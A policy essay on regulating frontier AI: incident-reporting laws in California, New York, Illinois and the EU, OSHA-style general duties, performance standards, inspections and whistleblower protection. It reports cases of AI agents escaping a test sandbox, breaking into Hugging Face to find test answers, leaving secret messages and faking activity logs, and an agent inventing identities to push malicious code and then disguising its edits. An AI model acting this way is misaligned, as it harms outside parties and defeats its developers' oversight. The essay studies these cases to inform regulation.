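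AI incident reports will probably also miss increases in harms that are already common. An AI agent breaking into a company's servers is unusual enough for someone to investigate. But if a new model makes email fraud 20 percent more common, no victim will know that a model was involved, let alone which one. Somebody would have to look for that harm, as researchers did in the Vioxx trials.

### What the state laws and EU rules require

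An **incident** is an event that caused harm, and a **near miss** is one that could have caused harm but did not. The American state laws use the term "critical safety incident", which covers very little of the second kind. Under California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, it means one of four things:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights without permission, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
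- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk much as the FRONTIER Act does, with the same threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Only the fourth category of incident can apply when nobody has been harmed. A developer whose weights were stolen would not have to report the theft under the first category until it led to an injury. That seems a serious gap, since a warning would be most useful in the early days after a theft.

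New York's RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026) and Illinois's SB 315 (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*) define almost the same four categories of incident as California's law. They differ from it mainly in how quickly incidents must be reported.

In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and a Code of Practice sets out how. *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff (Kodama and Chen, 2026), lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among its signatories. A company that has not signed the Code, such as Meta, must show another way that it complies with the Act.

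| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE | Illinois, SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 | Code since August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations | Same | Same | Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, unless exempted |
| What counts | The four categories above | Same | Same | Death; serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breaches |
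| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | European AI Office |
| What the regulator may do next | Review it and pass it to other officials | Review it, pass it on and recommend changes to the law | Same as New York | Demand information, evaluate the model, and restrict or withdraw it |

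All three states also set a 24-hour limit for telling the police or another suitable authority about a critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

New York gives developers 72 hours to report and California gives them 15 days, but New York's clock can also start earlier. California's starts when the developer discovers a critical safety incident, and a company could spend weeks deciding whether it has discovered one. New York's also starts once the developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief that one has occurred, according to the New York State Senate's *§ 1422. Reporting* (2026). OSHA gives ordinary employers only eight hours to report a worker's death and 24 hours to report an amputation or a hospital stay. But an employer can see an amputation, whereas a developer may need days to work out what its own agents did. A short first report followed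 by a fuller one fits this problem best. The state laws allow a developer to amend its report. The EU code requires updates at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution that covers the chain of events and the root cause.

California's reporting form requires only a date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" and whether the developer was using the model internally. This is enough to alert regulators to an incident but not to pool cases. If California, New York and Illinois each receive a paragraph of free text about an agent that evaded its monitoring, an analyst will have to group the reports by hand, which the FDA's coding does routinely.

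The largest difference from drug regulation is what happens after a developer reports an incident. California's emergency office can forward the report to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but SB 53 does not let the office order a developer to fix a model, add a warning or stop offering it. If a large developer fails to report, the Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to IRMI, an insurance research firm. Carahsoft, a technology supplier, gives the same figures for Illinois. In California and New York, these penalties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a smaller frontier developer must report incidents but does not face these fines if it fails to.

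Of the four, only the EU's rules send reports to a regulator that can withdraw the model. An American report could still lead to action if federal officials learned of it and used another power, as they did with Claude Fable.

### No published counts

Nobody outside government knows how many reports these laws have produced. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the web page where developers and the public submit reports in California, gives no figures. California's first anonymised summary is due from January 2027, New York's from January 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029.

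The number of incidents reported in California may be zero. At a hearing on 10 August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said that none of the frontier companies met the law's reporting thresholds when it passed. She added that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying", according to Mission Local (2026), a San Francisco news site. A count of zero could mean that nothing serious has happened, that the definition excludes what has happened, or that companies are breaking the law. Readers of the summary won't be able to tell which unless the state also checks for unreported incidents.

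### The hack that fell below California's threshold

The hearing was about an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In July, Hugging Face announced that an intruder had carried out more than 17,000 automated actions against it within hours. Days later, OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. It had been measuring how well its models could hack, with their usual safety filters switched off, on a network whose only route out was a service for fetching software. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models found a previously unknown flaw in that service, moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access, reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test, and broke in with stolen credentials.

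An official from California's emergency office told the hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was nowhere near $1 billion, which left only the fourth category, deception of the developer. SB 53 excludes deception during a test designed to elicit deception, but OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking. KQED therefore overstated the exclusion when it said the law expressly excludes the sort of evaluation OpenAI was running.

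Later evidence strengthened the case for a report. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated with OpenAI's permission and found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. Around 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack. If faking a log counts as using deception to subvert the developer's monitoring, the remaining question is whether the episode showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. Reasonable lawyers could disagree about that. But the official gave his answer on 10 August, before METR's findings came out late that month. In a drug case, nobody would wait to work out what had caused the harm before deciding whether to file a report.

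According to Mission Local, OpenAI also restricted the investigation to 18 days of activity, although the company had detected irregularities in May. The investigators agreed not to examine whether OpenAI's safeguards had been adequate or how well it had responded. California's Attorney General has since opened an inquiry, and OpenAI's leaders have called on lawmakers to strengthen SB 53.

### Would the laws cover the July 2026 test?

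At the end of the same month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had a similar surprise while running a hacking exercise on simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that in 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the internet. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

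In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI acknowledges that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on people being alert.

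For the test, AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that block hacking in the model's public version. Some tasks were misconfigured, so the agent wrongly believed it could not solve them within the rules. AISI also can't be sure when the agent understood that its targets were real. The episode is therefore a poor guide to how often such behaviour would occur in ordinary use, though it is still good evidence that the model was capable of it.

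California's law almost certainly did not require a report. The duty to report falls on developers, so Anthropic would have had to file it, and AISI had no duty. Nobody stole the weights, and the incident caused no injury or catastrophic harm. The agent deceived a volunteer programmer and other users of GitHub, which hosted the project. But the fourth category, the only one that does not depend on harm, covers only deception of the model's own developer.

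New York's and Illinois's laws were not yet in force, but they would not have changed the answer. They use the same four categories, and the 72-hour deadline applies only to an event that qualifies under one of them.

The EU rules come closer to covering the rejected code but probably don't cover it either. They include less extreme harm, such as serious property damage, but still require actual harm. The nearest category is a serious cybersecurity breach, which Anthropic would have had to report within five days, but the rejected code was only an attempted breach. If the maintainer had accepted the code and it had spread to other companies' systems, Anthropic would probably have had to report it. The Hugging Face hack is much more likely to qualify, because the agents did get in.

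The public learned of both episodes because organisations chose to disclose them, which does not always happen. Mission Local cites a Reuters report linking OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which had not been public before.

### Making near misses reportable

An earlier version of New York's bill defined safety incidents more broadly. According to the law firm Willkie (2025), it included events that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Anthropic might well have had to report the July test under that wording. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the final version, which Governor Hochul signed in March 2026, follows California's definitions much more closely. The FRONTIER bill in Congress also defines incidents more broadly than the state laws do.

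The FDA's rules for medical devices have a more practical wording. A manufacturer must report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a recurrence would be likely to cause or contribute to death or serious injury. If an infusion pump runs too fast, the malfunction is reportable even if a nurse happens to be watching and stops it in time. This test is useful because it doesn't depend on whether luck prevented the injury. Under the same test for AI, whether an incident was reportable would depend on what would probably have happened if a tired maintainer had approved the code.

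Reporting requirements need some limit, because agents constantly attempt things they are not allowed to do. If a coding agent tries to open a file it has no permission to read and the computer refuses, the control has worked. A regulator that received a report each time would soon stop reading them. A workable rule might require a prompt report when an agent acts without authority against a real outside person or system, whether or not it succeeds. Developers could just count the attempts that their own controls block. California already has a suitable channel for those counts. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

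In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim review nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries. They set out seven questions for designing one for AI: what the system is for, who sends and receives reports, which kinds of incident it covers, whether it includes near misses or only actual harm, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters stay anonymous, and what happens after a report.

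Companies that must report incidents to an agency that can punish them have a reason to interpret "incident" narrowly. Aviation addresses this with a separate channel for near misses. American pilots can send confidential reports to NASA, which does not regulate them, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. A pilot who nearly landed on the wrong runway is often the only person who knows why it happened, so learning the cause is more useful than imposing a fine.

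Frontier developers could receive protection like that given to pilots who report their own mistakes, but it should probably be less generous, because a developer might be reporting the foreseeable result of a decision to save money on monitoring. The protection could stop officials from using the report itself as evidence while leaving them free to penalise failures they prove by other means. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public-records requests but does not shield developers from enforcement over what they report.

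Lindsey Gailmard, Drew Spence and Daniel Ho, in *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025), emphasise a different purpose: learning about harms that nobody predicted before release. They think a government could build such a system gradually, without a large new agency, and use its findings to regulate only where a gap exists. The need to find unpredicted harms is a good reason to let people other than developers report, and to accept reports that fit no existing category. All three state laws provide a form for members of the public, but they require officials to review only developers' reports and say officials "may" review the public's. This leaves a company like Hugging Face, which noticed the attack on its systems before the developer realised its own models were responsible, in a weak position.

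Definitions will also need to change as models do. Responding to criticism after the hack, Governor Newsom's office said that SB 53 "was designed to be updated". The law requires a yearly review of which models and developers it covers, but not of its definition of a critical safety incident, which is the part that failed in July. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that any federal law should let an agency adjust which incidents developers must report, because Congress can take years to amend a law even when everyone agrees on the change.

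### Usage logs as a missing denominator

AI developers have one large advantage over drug companies. When customers use a model through the developer's own service, the developer can record what they asked, what the model did and how many times they used it. The FDA's ratio leaves out the number of patients because the agency often doesn't know it, but an AI developer could supply the exact number of uses.

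Suppose users report 30 cases of an agent deleting files without permission, and the developer's records show 10 million agent sessions. The reported rate is 3 per million. The developer then examines a random sample of 100,000 sessions and finds the same fault in 5 of them, or 50 per million. This suggests about 500 cases in all, of which users reported 6 percent. Because the sample contains only five cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 16 to 117 per million, but even the low end is about five times the reported rate. A larger sample would narrow the range. Drug regulators need a separate research project to learn this much about under-reporting.

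Developers can also search past records for incidents they missed. After Claude models reached the open internet in four incidents during hacking evaluations, Anthropic scanned stored transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. The result is useful evidence, although Anthropic was checking itself with its own model. An outside body could test such a search by planting a few known incidents in the records and checking whether the search finds them.

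Logs still record only what passes between the user and the model. They will show that an agent deleted a file during a session. They may show that someone asked about a toxin, but not whether that person was a student or whether they later made the toxin. The developer would know how many times the model was used, but would have no reliable count of the harms that happened outside the session.

Privacy is a serious objection to relying on logs, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles, and companies paste in trade secrets. If a regulator could read all of this to find incidents, it would have a surveillance tool far more intrusive than the FDA's database. Some business customers also pay for services that keep no lasting record. It would be better for the regulator to specify the search and the developer to run it and return only counts. An independent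 auditor could read a small random sample with names removed. Developers could keep detailed logs of high-risk agent sessions for longer than ordinary conversations. This approach would lose some information, but regulators rarely need to know who a user was to learn how often an agent broke its limits.

Internal use raises fewer privacy problems, and the developer can log all of it. But only the developer holds the records, and the agents may be able to alter them, as OpenAI's agents did. Logs of powerful agents should therefore go to a separate system that the agents cannot write to.

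Developers who release a model's weights mostly lose the ability to see how it is used. They may know how many times people have downloaded the model, but one download could serve a single hobbyist or a company with a million customers, and whoever runs the model decides whether to keep logs. Hosting companies that run it could report incidents on behalf of their customers. For private copies, regulators would have to depend on victims and security researchers to notice the harm and trace it to a model. AI regulators would then know less than drug regulators do, because patients can identify a drug from its label.

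## General safety duties and performance standards

A California official said the Hugging Face hack did not meet the state's threshold for an incident report. Lawmakers who list dangers in advance will usually leave some out. Congress allowed for such omissions in 1970 by backing up OSHA's specific standards with the general duty clause, which covers recognised serious hazards that no standard addresses.

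The Economic Policy Institute's *EPI comment on OSHA's “Interpretation of the General Duty Clause” proposed rule* lists extreme heat, infectious diseases and workplace violence among the hazards without an OSHA standard. Frontier AI has even fewer binding safety standards, so regulators would have to rely mostly on a general duty for developers.

### What a regulator would have to prove

OSHA's enforcement director listed what the agency must prove in a 2003 letter (Fairfax (2003), in *Elements necessary for a violation of the General Duty Clause*):

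1. The employer failed to remove a hazard that its own employees faced.
2. The employer or its industry recognised the hazard.
3. The hazard was causing, or was likely to cause, death or serious physical harm.
4. A feasible and useful way to correct the hazard existed.

Suppose Congress placed the same duty on AI developers and extended it to the public. A developer releases a model that is very good at working out why laboratory experiments fail. A man with two years of university biology uses it to solve problems that had stopped him from growing a dangerous virus. The police arrest him before he finishes, and the regulator cites the developer.

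The regulator could probably prove a hazard even if nobody had been hurt, just as OSHA can cite an employer for an unguarded saw before it cuts anyone. The regulator should describe the hazard as something the developer controls, such as a public model that gives real help towards a biological weapon, because the developer does not control the people who might misuse the model.

The commission that hears OSHA cases has generally applied the word "likely" to the result of an accident, assuming one happens. OSHA must show that the accident could plausibly occur and that death or serious injury would be a likely result, but not that the accident itself is probable. This reading suits rare catastrophes well. A drafter of an AI law should write it into the text, because "likely" could otherwise be an obstacle when hardly any users want to make a weapon.

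### When a danger counts as recognised

According to Safety News Alert's *OSHA general duty clause*, OSHA's manual for inspectors gives three ways to show that a hazard was recognised: the employer knew about it, the industry knew about it, or it was a matter of common sense. In the virus case, the regulator could cite the developer's own test results and the leading developers' published safety policies, which treat biological weapons as a serious danger.

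A general duty would be harder to enforce against newer dangers, because the regulator would have to prove that the industry recognised them. Before July 2026, for example, the industry may not have recognised that agents taking a hacking test might break into another company to look for the answers. Researchers had warned for years that models could escape from test environments, but a developer could argue that these warnings were too general. In a case against a company called Penrod, a judge threw out a citation that OSHA had issued after an accident, because the agency had not proved that the hazard was recognised. The Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission (OSHRC) adopted the judge's decision, though one member thought it ignored precedent.

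A duty based on knowledge can also discourage testing, because a developer that tests its model and finds a danger creates records that will help the regulator's case, while one that never looked has none. Holding employers to what their industry knows partly corrects this, since they can't plead ignorance of something their competitors know. This works less well at the frontier, where one company may have the only model capable of causing a particular harm. A general duty for AI would therefore need a separate duty to test.

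An employer that complies with a specific OSHA standard has usually met its duty for that hazard under the general duty clause. But if the employer knows that the standard does not protect workers adequately, it must do more, as the Congressional Research Service's *The OSH Act* explains. Under the same rule, an AI developer could not rely on passing an official test if its staff knew an easy way around the safeguards.

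### When a remedy counts as feasible

OSHA must also say what the employer should have done. In OSHRC's *Davey Tree Expert Company and Florida Power and Light Company, Intervenor*, all three commissioners agreed that the agency had failed to show that its proposed measures were feasible and likely to help. In the virus case, the regulator might argue that the developer should have blocked detailed laboratory advice unless the user could prove they worked at a recognised institution.

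The developer might reply that the restriction would not have reduced the danger, because a free rival model would have given the man the same help. If true, this is a serious defence under the clause as OSHA has to apply it. But every developer could make the same argument by pointing to the others, so an AI law would need to judge a measure by what it would achieve if all developers adopted it.

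The developer might also argue that refusing to discuss laboratory work would make a general-purpose model a different product. SeaWorld made a similar argument after a killer whale drowned a trainer during a show in Florida in 2010. OSHA cited the company for letting trainers work close to the whales with no barrier or reliable separation. SeaWorld replied that a danger inherent in the show could not be a "recognised hazard", and that OSHA's measures would change the nature of its business. A judge and then a federal appeals court rejected these arguments. By the time of the hearing, SeaWorld had adopted the separation measures, the shows had continued, and there was no evidence that profits had suffered, according to Keller and Heckman's *Applying OSHA's General Duty Clause to Inherently Risky Professional Activities*.

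Brett Kavanaugh, then an appeals court judge, dissented because he thought the ruling effectively banned a popular show. In July 2025 OSHA accepted his view and proposed an exception for "inherently risky" professional activities. It would apply if the employer had made reasonable efforts and could not remove the hazard without fundamentally altering the activity. A similar exception for AI could be very wide, because developers could describe almost any restriction as a fundamental change to a model meant to answer everything.

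For an open-weight model, no measure may be feasible after release. The duty would have to cover the decision to publish the weights.

### Whom the duty protects

OSHA could not bring the virus case under current law, because the general duty clause protects only an employer's own employees. In 2022 the Supreme Court blocked OSHA's rule on COVID-19 vaccination and testing, reasoning that the agency was trying to regulate a risk the public faced everywhere. A pandemic would likewise threaten everyone, including AI developers' employees.

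Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 is a closer precedent because it also requires employers to protect people outside their employment, so far as is reasonably practicable. After a rollercoaster crash at Alton Towers seriously injured visitors in 2015, a court fined the park's operator £5 million under the Act. The Act also requires an accused employer to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. The same rule would help a regulator of frontier AI, since the developer knows far more than any official about which safeguards it could have used.

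OSHA's penalties would need to change as well. The agency once tried to fine a fertiliser company separately for each of the 87 workers it had exposed to an explosion. The Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission decided that the general duty clause allows a fine for each violation but not for each employee, and an appeals court upheld the decision (opinion available on FindLaw). On that reading, a developer that put millions of people at risk through one unsafe model would have committed one violation, with a maximum fine of about $165,000.

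### A duty of care for AI developers

In September 2026, Senate negotiators were discussing a bill that would place something close to a general duty on frontier developers. Companies would have a "duty of care" to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, according to Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. The bill would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on some of those risks.

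According to Rozen (2026), in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, the Secretary of Commerce could also demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps, and could send government auditors to test its products. The developer would then have to show that its precautions were reasonable, whereas under OSHA's clause the agency has to show that an employer's were not.

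Rozen could not establish what would count as "reasonable", and Stan noted that no text had been published. The talks then stalled. Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, said in late September that the two parties had not agreed and that any committee action would have to wait until after the November election (Everett and Gold 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). President Trump had suggested that existing powers were enough, so he might not have signed the bill anyway.

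Developers may already owe a duty of care under tort law, which lets people sue for harm. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues argue in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) that voluntary AI standards can carry legal weight, because American courts look at customs and standards when they decide whether a company was negligent. A company can follow custom and still be negligent. In a 1932 case, a court held the owner of two tugboats responsible for lost barges because the tugs had no working radios to receive storm warnings. Most tugs had none, but a radio was cheap compared with the cargo.

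The judge in that case, Learned Hand, later expressed the idea as a formula. A company is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. Strictly, P should be the reduction in probability that the precaution achieves. Suppose better screening of a model's users would cost $20 million a year, and a biological attack would cause $50 billion in losses. If screening lowers the yearly chance of an attack by 0.1 percentage points, it prevents an average of $50 million in losses a year, so omitting it is negligent. If the reduction is only 0.001 percentage points, screening prevents an average of $500,000 a year, and omitting it is reasonable. Experts can't currently tell a court which estimate is closer to the truth.

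A lawsuit could also fail because a court might decide that the attacker's crime, rather than the developer's carelessness, caused the deaths. Kierans and colleagues prefer the nuclear industry's rule, which keeps operators liable for what third parties do if the operator's security was inadequate. They also point out that a nuclear disaster could cost more than the whole industry could pay. The same is true of the worst AI disasters, and a company has little reason to worry about damages beyond what would bankrupt it. In October 2026 a House Democrat proposed a draft bill to make it easier to sue AI developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The bill would probably do more to help victims of ordinary harms than to prevent catastrophes, because prevention requires someone to enforce the duty before anyone is hurt.

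### Rules that fix the method and rules that fix the result

A general duty gives a company very little practical guidance, so specific standards supply the detail. The two main kinds are prescriptive standards, which specify the method a company must use, and **performance standards**, which specify the result and let the company choose the method.

OSHA's lockout/tagout standard is largely prescriptive. Before servicing a machine, a worker must follow set steps to physically disconnect it from its power source. Peters (2026), who defends employers for a living, complained to Congress in *Written Testimony of Melissa K. Peters* that the rule hasn't kept up with technology since OSHA issued it in 1989. A modern packaging line can have a "light curtain" that detects a hand and stops the machine in under 20 milliseconds, but the employer gets no credit for it under the rule. Workers often skip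 the full procedure when a jam is quick to clear. Peters concedes, however, that electronics can fail in ways a padlock can't.

OSHA's general machine-guarding standard is a performance standard. It requires employers to protect workers from dangers such as moving parts, and gives barriers and electronic devices as examples of how to do so. An inspector can check the protection by seeing whether a worker's hand could reach a blade.

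The legal scholar Cary Coglianese has long argued that performance standards depend on this kind of checking. If the regulator can't measure the result, it can't tell whether a company has achieved it. New Zealand had this problem in the 1990s, when a new building code set goals such as keeping out water and let builders choose how to meet them. Inspectors could not tell whether a new wall would still be dry in ten years. Tens of thousands of homes leaked, and many rotted.

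In 2003 Coglianese and David Lazer recommended a different approach, management-based regulation, for industries where companies vary widely and results are hard to measure. The regulator requires each company to study its own dangers, plan how to control them, and carry out the plan.

| Kind of rule | What the regulator fixes | Where it suits | Possible rule for a frontier developer |
|---|---|---|---|
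| Prescriptive | The method | Companies are alike and one method works for all | Encrypt model weights in storage |
| Performance | The result | Companies differ, but the regulator can measure the result | Keep a model's measured help towards a biological weapon below a limit |
| Management-based | How the company plans and supervises its work | Companies differ and the result is hard to measure | Identify dangers, plan controls, keep records and let auditors check them |

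### Trying to write a standard for a frontier model

A performance standard for the virus case might set a limit of 5 percentage points on how much access to the model may raise the share of people with basic biology training who can complete a set series of laboratory tasks.

To check this, the regulator would need to run an experiment. It would recruit people with the right training and randomly assign them to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, but only one could also use the model. Everyone would attempt the same tasks with a harmless organism, and the regulator would compare how many people in each group succeeded.

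The experiment would have to be fairly large. Suppose 5 percent of people succeed without the model, and the model makes no difference. The regulator would need about 235 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of showing, with 95 percent confidence, that the model is within the limit. If the law allowed an increase of only 1 percentage point, the regulator would need about 5,900 per group. These people would need laboratory space for weeks or months, and the developer might have replaced the model by the time they finished.

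The result would also depend on which tools the comparison group could use. If its members could consult older AI models, which people can download free, more of them would succeed each year. A new model might then add little and pass easily, even as the number of people able to make a weapon grew. If the regulator banned all AI from the comparison group, the test would measure the total help AI provides, but the regulator might blame one developer for help that was already widely available.

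The experiment would have other limits. Volunteers may not try as hard as a terrorist to get past a model's safeguards. Success with a harmless organism only roughly predicts success with a dangerous one. A developer could also train its model to refuse the particular tasks in the test, which would improve the score without making the model much safer. The standard would also cover only one danger, so cyberattacks and loss of control would need their own standards.

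Some narrower results are easier to measure. An inspector could plant several hundred unauthorised actions in the activity of a developer's internal agents and require the monitoring system to catch 99 percent of them. This would be a good standard to start with, but it is weaker than the check on a machine guard, because a capable agent may hide its actions better than the inspector hides the planted ones.

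Draft laws have already run into this difficulty. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* lists "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" among the terms the draft would define. The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, would have private evaluators judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its remaining risks. That is a performance standard in form, but evaluators cannot yet measure either the benefits or the risks with much confidence.

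### Requiring good management instead

In 2025 Coglianese and Colton Crum applied the case for management-based rules to AI in *Leashes, Not Guardrails*. They argued that AI systems are too varied and change too fast for fixed guardrails. They wanted regulators to make companies supervise their AI tools, much as a dog owner uses a leash to let the dog explore while staying responsible for it.

California's SB 53 is largely management-based. It requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, but it doesn't set a maximum acceptable level of risk. OSHA's rule for preventing major chemical accidents is also mainly management-based.

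Evidence from other industries is mildly encouraging. The economist Lori Bennear studied American states that required factories to plan how they would cut pollution. Factories under these laws reduced their toxic releases more than similar factories elsewhere, even where the law did not require them to carry out the plans. The advantage seems to have faded after about six years.

Companies can also treat safety plans as paperwork. Peters has reviewed many of the workplace violence plans that California now requires from most employers, and finds them nearly identical across unrelated industries. Many state that in an emergency "employees will be alerted by voice". She blames prescriptive rules, but the law she describes mostly requires employers to identify hazards, write a plan and train people, which is management-based regulation. The rules she prefers would not necessarily avoid the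 problem. There are few enough frontier developers that a regulator could read every plan closely and compare it with what the company's engineers do, though OSHA could never do this for millions of workplaces.

### How long a standard takes

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 58 significant standards that OSHA issued between 1981 and 2010. They took between 15 months and 19 years to issue, and more than seven years on average. Seven years before December 2026, OpenAI's best public language model was GPT-2, whose stories often became incoherent within a page.

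The courts are one reason for the delay. In 1978 OSHA cut the permitted level of benzene, a chemical that causes leukaemia, from 10 parts per million of air to 1. Most of its evidence came from workers exposed to levels well above 10 parts per million. The agency assumed that no level was safe and set the lowest limit it considered feasible. The Supreme Court struck the limit down in 1980. Justice Stevens wrote in the main opinion that OSHA must first show that a "significant risk" exists and that the new rule would reduce it.

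Stevens wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant, but a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly breathing petrol vapour might well be. He left the agency to choose a threshold between them and allowed it to make cautious assumptions as long as reputable scientists supported them. OSHA then estimated the risk in numbers and reissued the same limit in 1987.

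If a court applied this test to AI, a regulator might struggle to show a significant risk from a model that had never caused a disaster. Benzene had made people ill at high doses, so scientists could extrapolate to lower ones. Estimates of catastrophic AI risk rest mainly on experiments, near misses and expert judgement, and experts' estimates differ by far more than a factor of ten. A judge might accept the view of reputable scientists that the risk is serious, or might dismiss it as speculation.

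But the Court was interpreting OSHA's statute, so Congress could set a different test for AI. It could let the regulator act on credible evidence that a catastrophe is possible, or require developers to show that the risk is small. The regulator would also need power to issue temporary standards quickly and revise them as tests improve, because otherwise the models its first standard covers might no longer be in use.

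### Whether inspections prevent injuries

Standards and duties achieve little if nobody checks them. Whether inspections help is hard to measure because OSHA often inspects a workplace after an accident, so inspected workplaces tend to look more dangerous than others. They may also improve afterwards even if the inspection had no effect, because a bad year is usually followed by a more normal one.

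In a 2012 study in *Science*, David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson measured the effects of inspections that California's state safety agency had assigned at random to some workplaces in dangerous industries. They matched each of 409 inspected workplaces with a similar one that the agency could have picked but didn't. Injuries fell by 9.4 percent more at the inspected workplaces, and the cost of injuries fell by 26 percent more. They found no detectable loss of jobs or sales, and the inspected companies were no more likely to fail.

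Random selection makes this much better evidence than most regulators have about their own work. A study of this size could miss a small loss of jobs, but the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that inspections do serious economic damage. A later study by the same researchers found that random federal OSHA inspections reduced serious injuries by a similar amount, about 9 percent.

The finding carries over to AI only in part. AI catastrophes would be too rare for researchers to detect a 9 percent change, as they can with workplace injuries. There are also too few frontier developers to compare an inspected group with an uninspected one. A regulator could instead choose projects at random within each company, inspect them without warning, and later count security lapses and unmonitored agents in the inspected and uninspected projects. Word of an inspection would spread between teams,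 which would make its effect look smaller than it was. The inspections would still be worthwhile, since developers would not know which project would be inspected next.

### Protecting employees who report dangers

Inspectors depend heavily on workers to tell them where to look. OSHA investigates complaints of retaliation under more than 20 federal laws, including laws that protect airline and financial workers who report wrongdoing. Its investigators determine whether the employer punished the worker for making a report, and they don't need to settle whether the worker was right about the aircraft or the accounts.

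Employees of AI companies have patchier protection. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and risked losing nearly $2 million in shares. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that private-sector laws generally protect people who report particular kinds of wrongdoing, while many dangers that worry AI researchers are not illegal. The paper considers a hypothetical OpenAI employee who foresaw the Hugging Face attack and warned the government. It isn't clear that federal law would have protected that person.

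The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bill from Republican Senator Chuck Grassley, would fill much of this gap. It would protect workers who report violations of the law, security weaknesses that could let someone steal advanced AI, or a company's failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Workers would need only a reasonable belief that their report is true. California's SB 53 sets a higher bar, protecting warnings about dangers only when those dangers meet the law's threshold for catastrophic risk.

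The bill covers contractors, including, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, the outside workers whom AI companies hire for safety testing. If a developer dismissed a contractor who had told a congressional committee that the developer's agents were running unmonitored, the contractor would complain to the Secretary of Labor, who normally passes such cases to OSHA. The case would follow procedures that Congress wrote for airline workers. The contractor would have to show that the report to the committee contributed to the dismissal. The developer would then lose unless it had clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the contractor anyway.

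If the department did not decide within 180 days, the contractor could ask for a jury trial in federal court. A successful contractor would get the job back, with double back pay and legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or require private arbitration first. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons offered nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the protections' best chance of reaching a vote.

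The bill protects reports to managers, regulators, law enforcement and Congress, but not to journalists or the public. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, wants it to cover public disclosure as well when other channels have failed or the danger is serious and imminent. That exception seems more important in AI than in aviation, where a mechanic can report a cracked wing to an agency with the expertise to assess it and the power to ground the aircraft. An employee at an AI company may find that no official who receives the warning has both the skill to judge it and clear legal power to act on it.

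## What testing and incident counts can show about rare catastrophes

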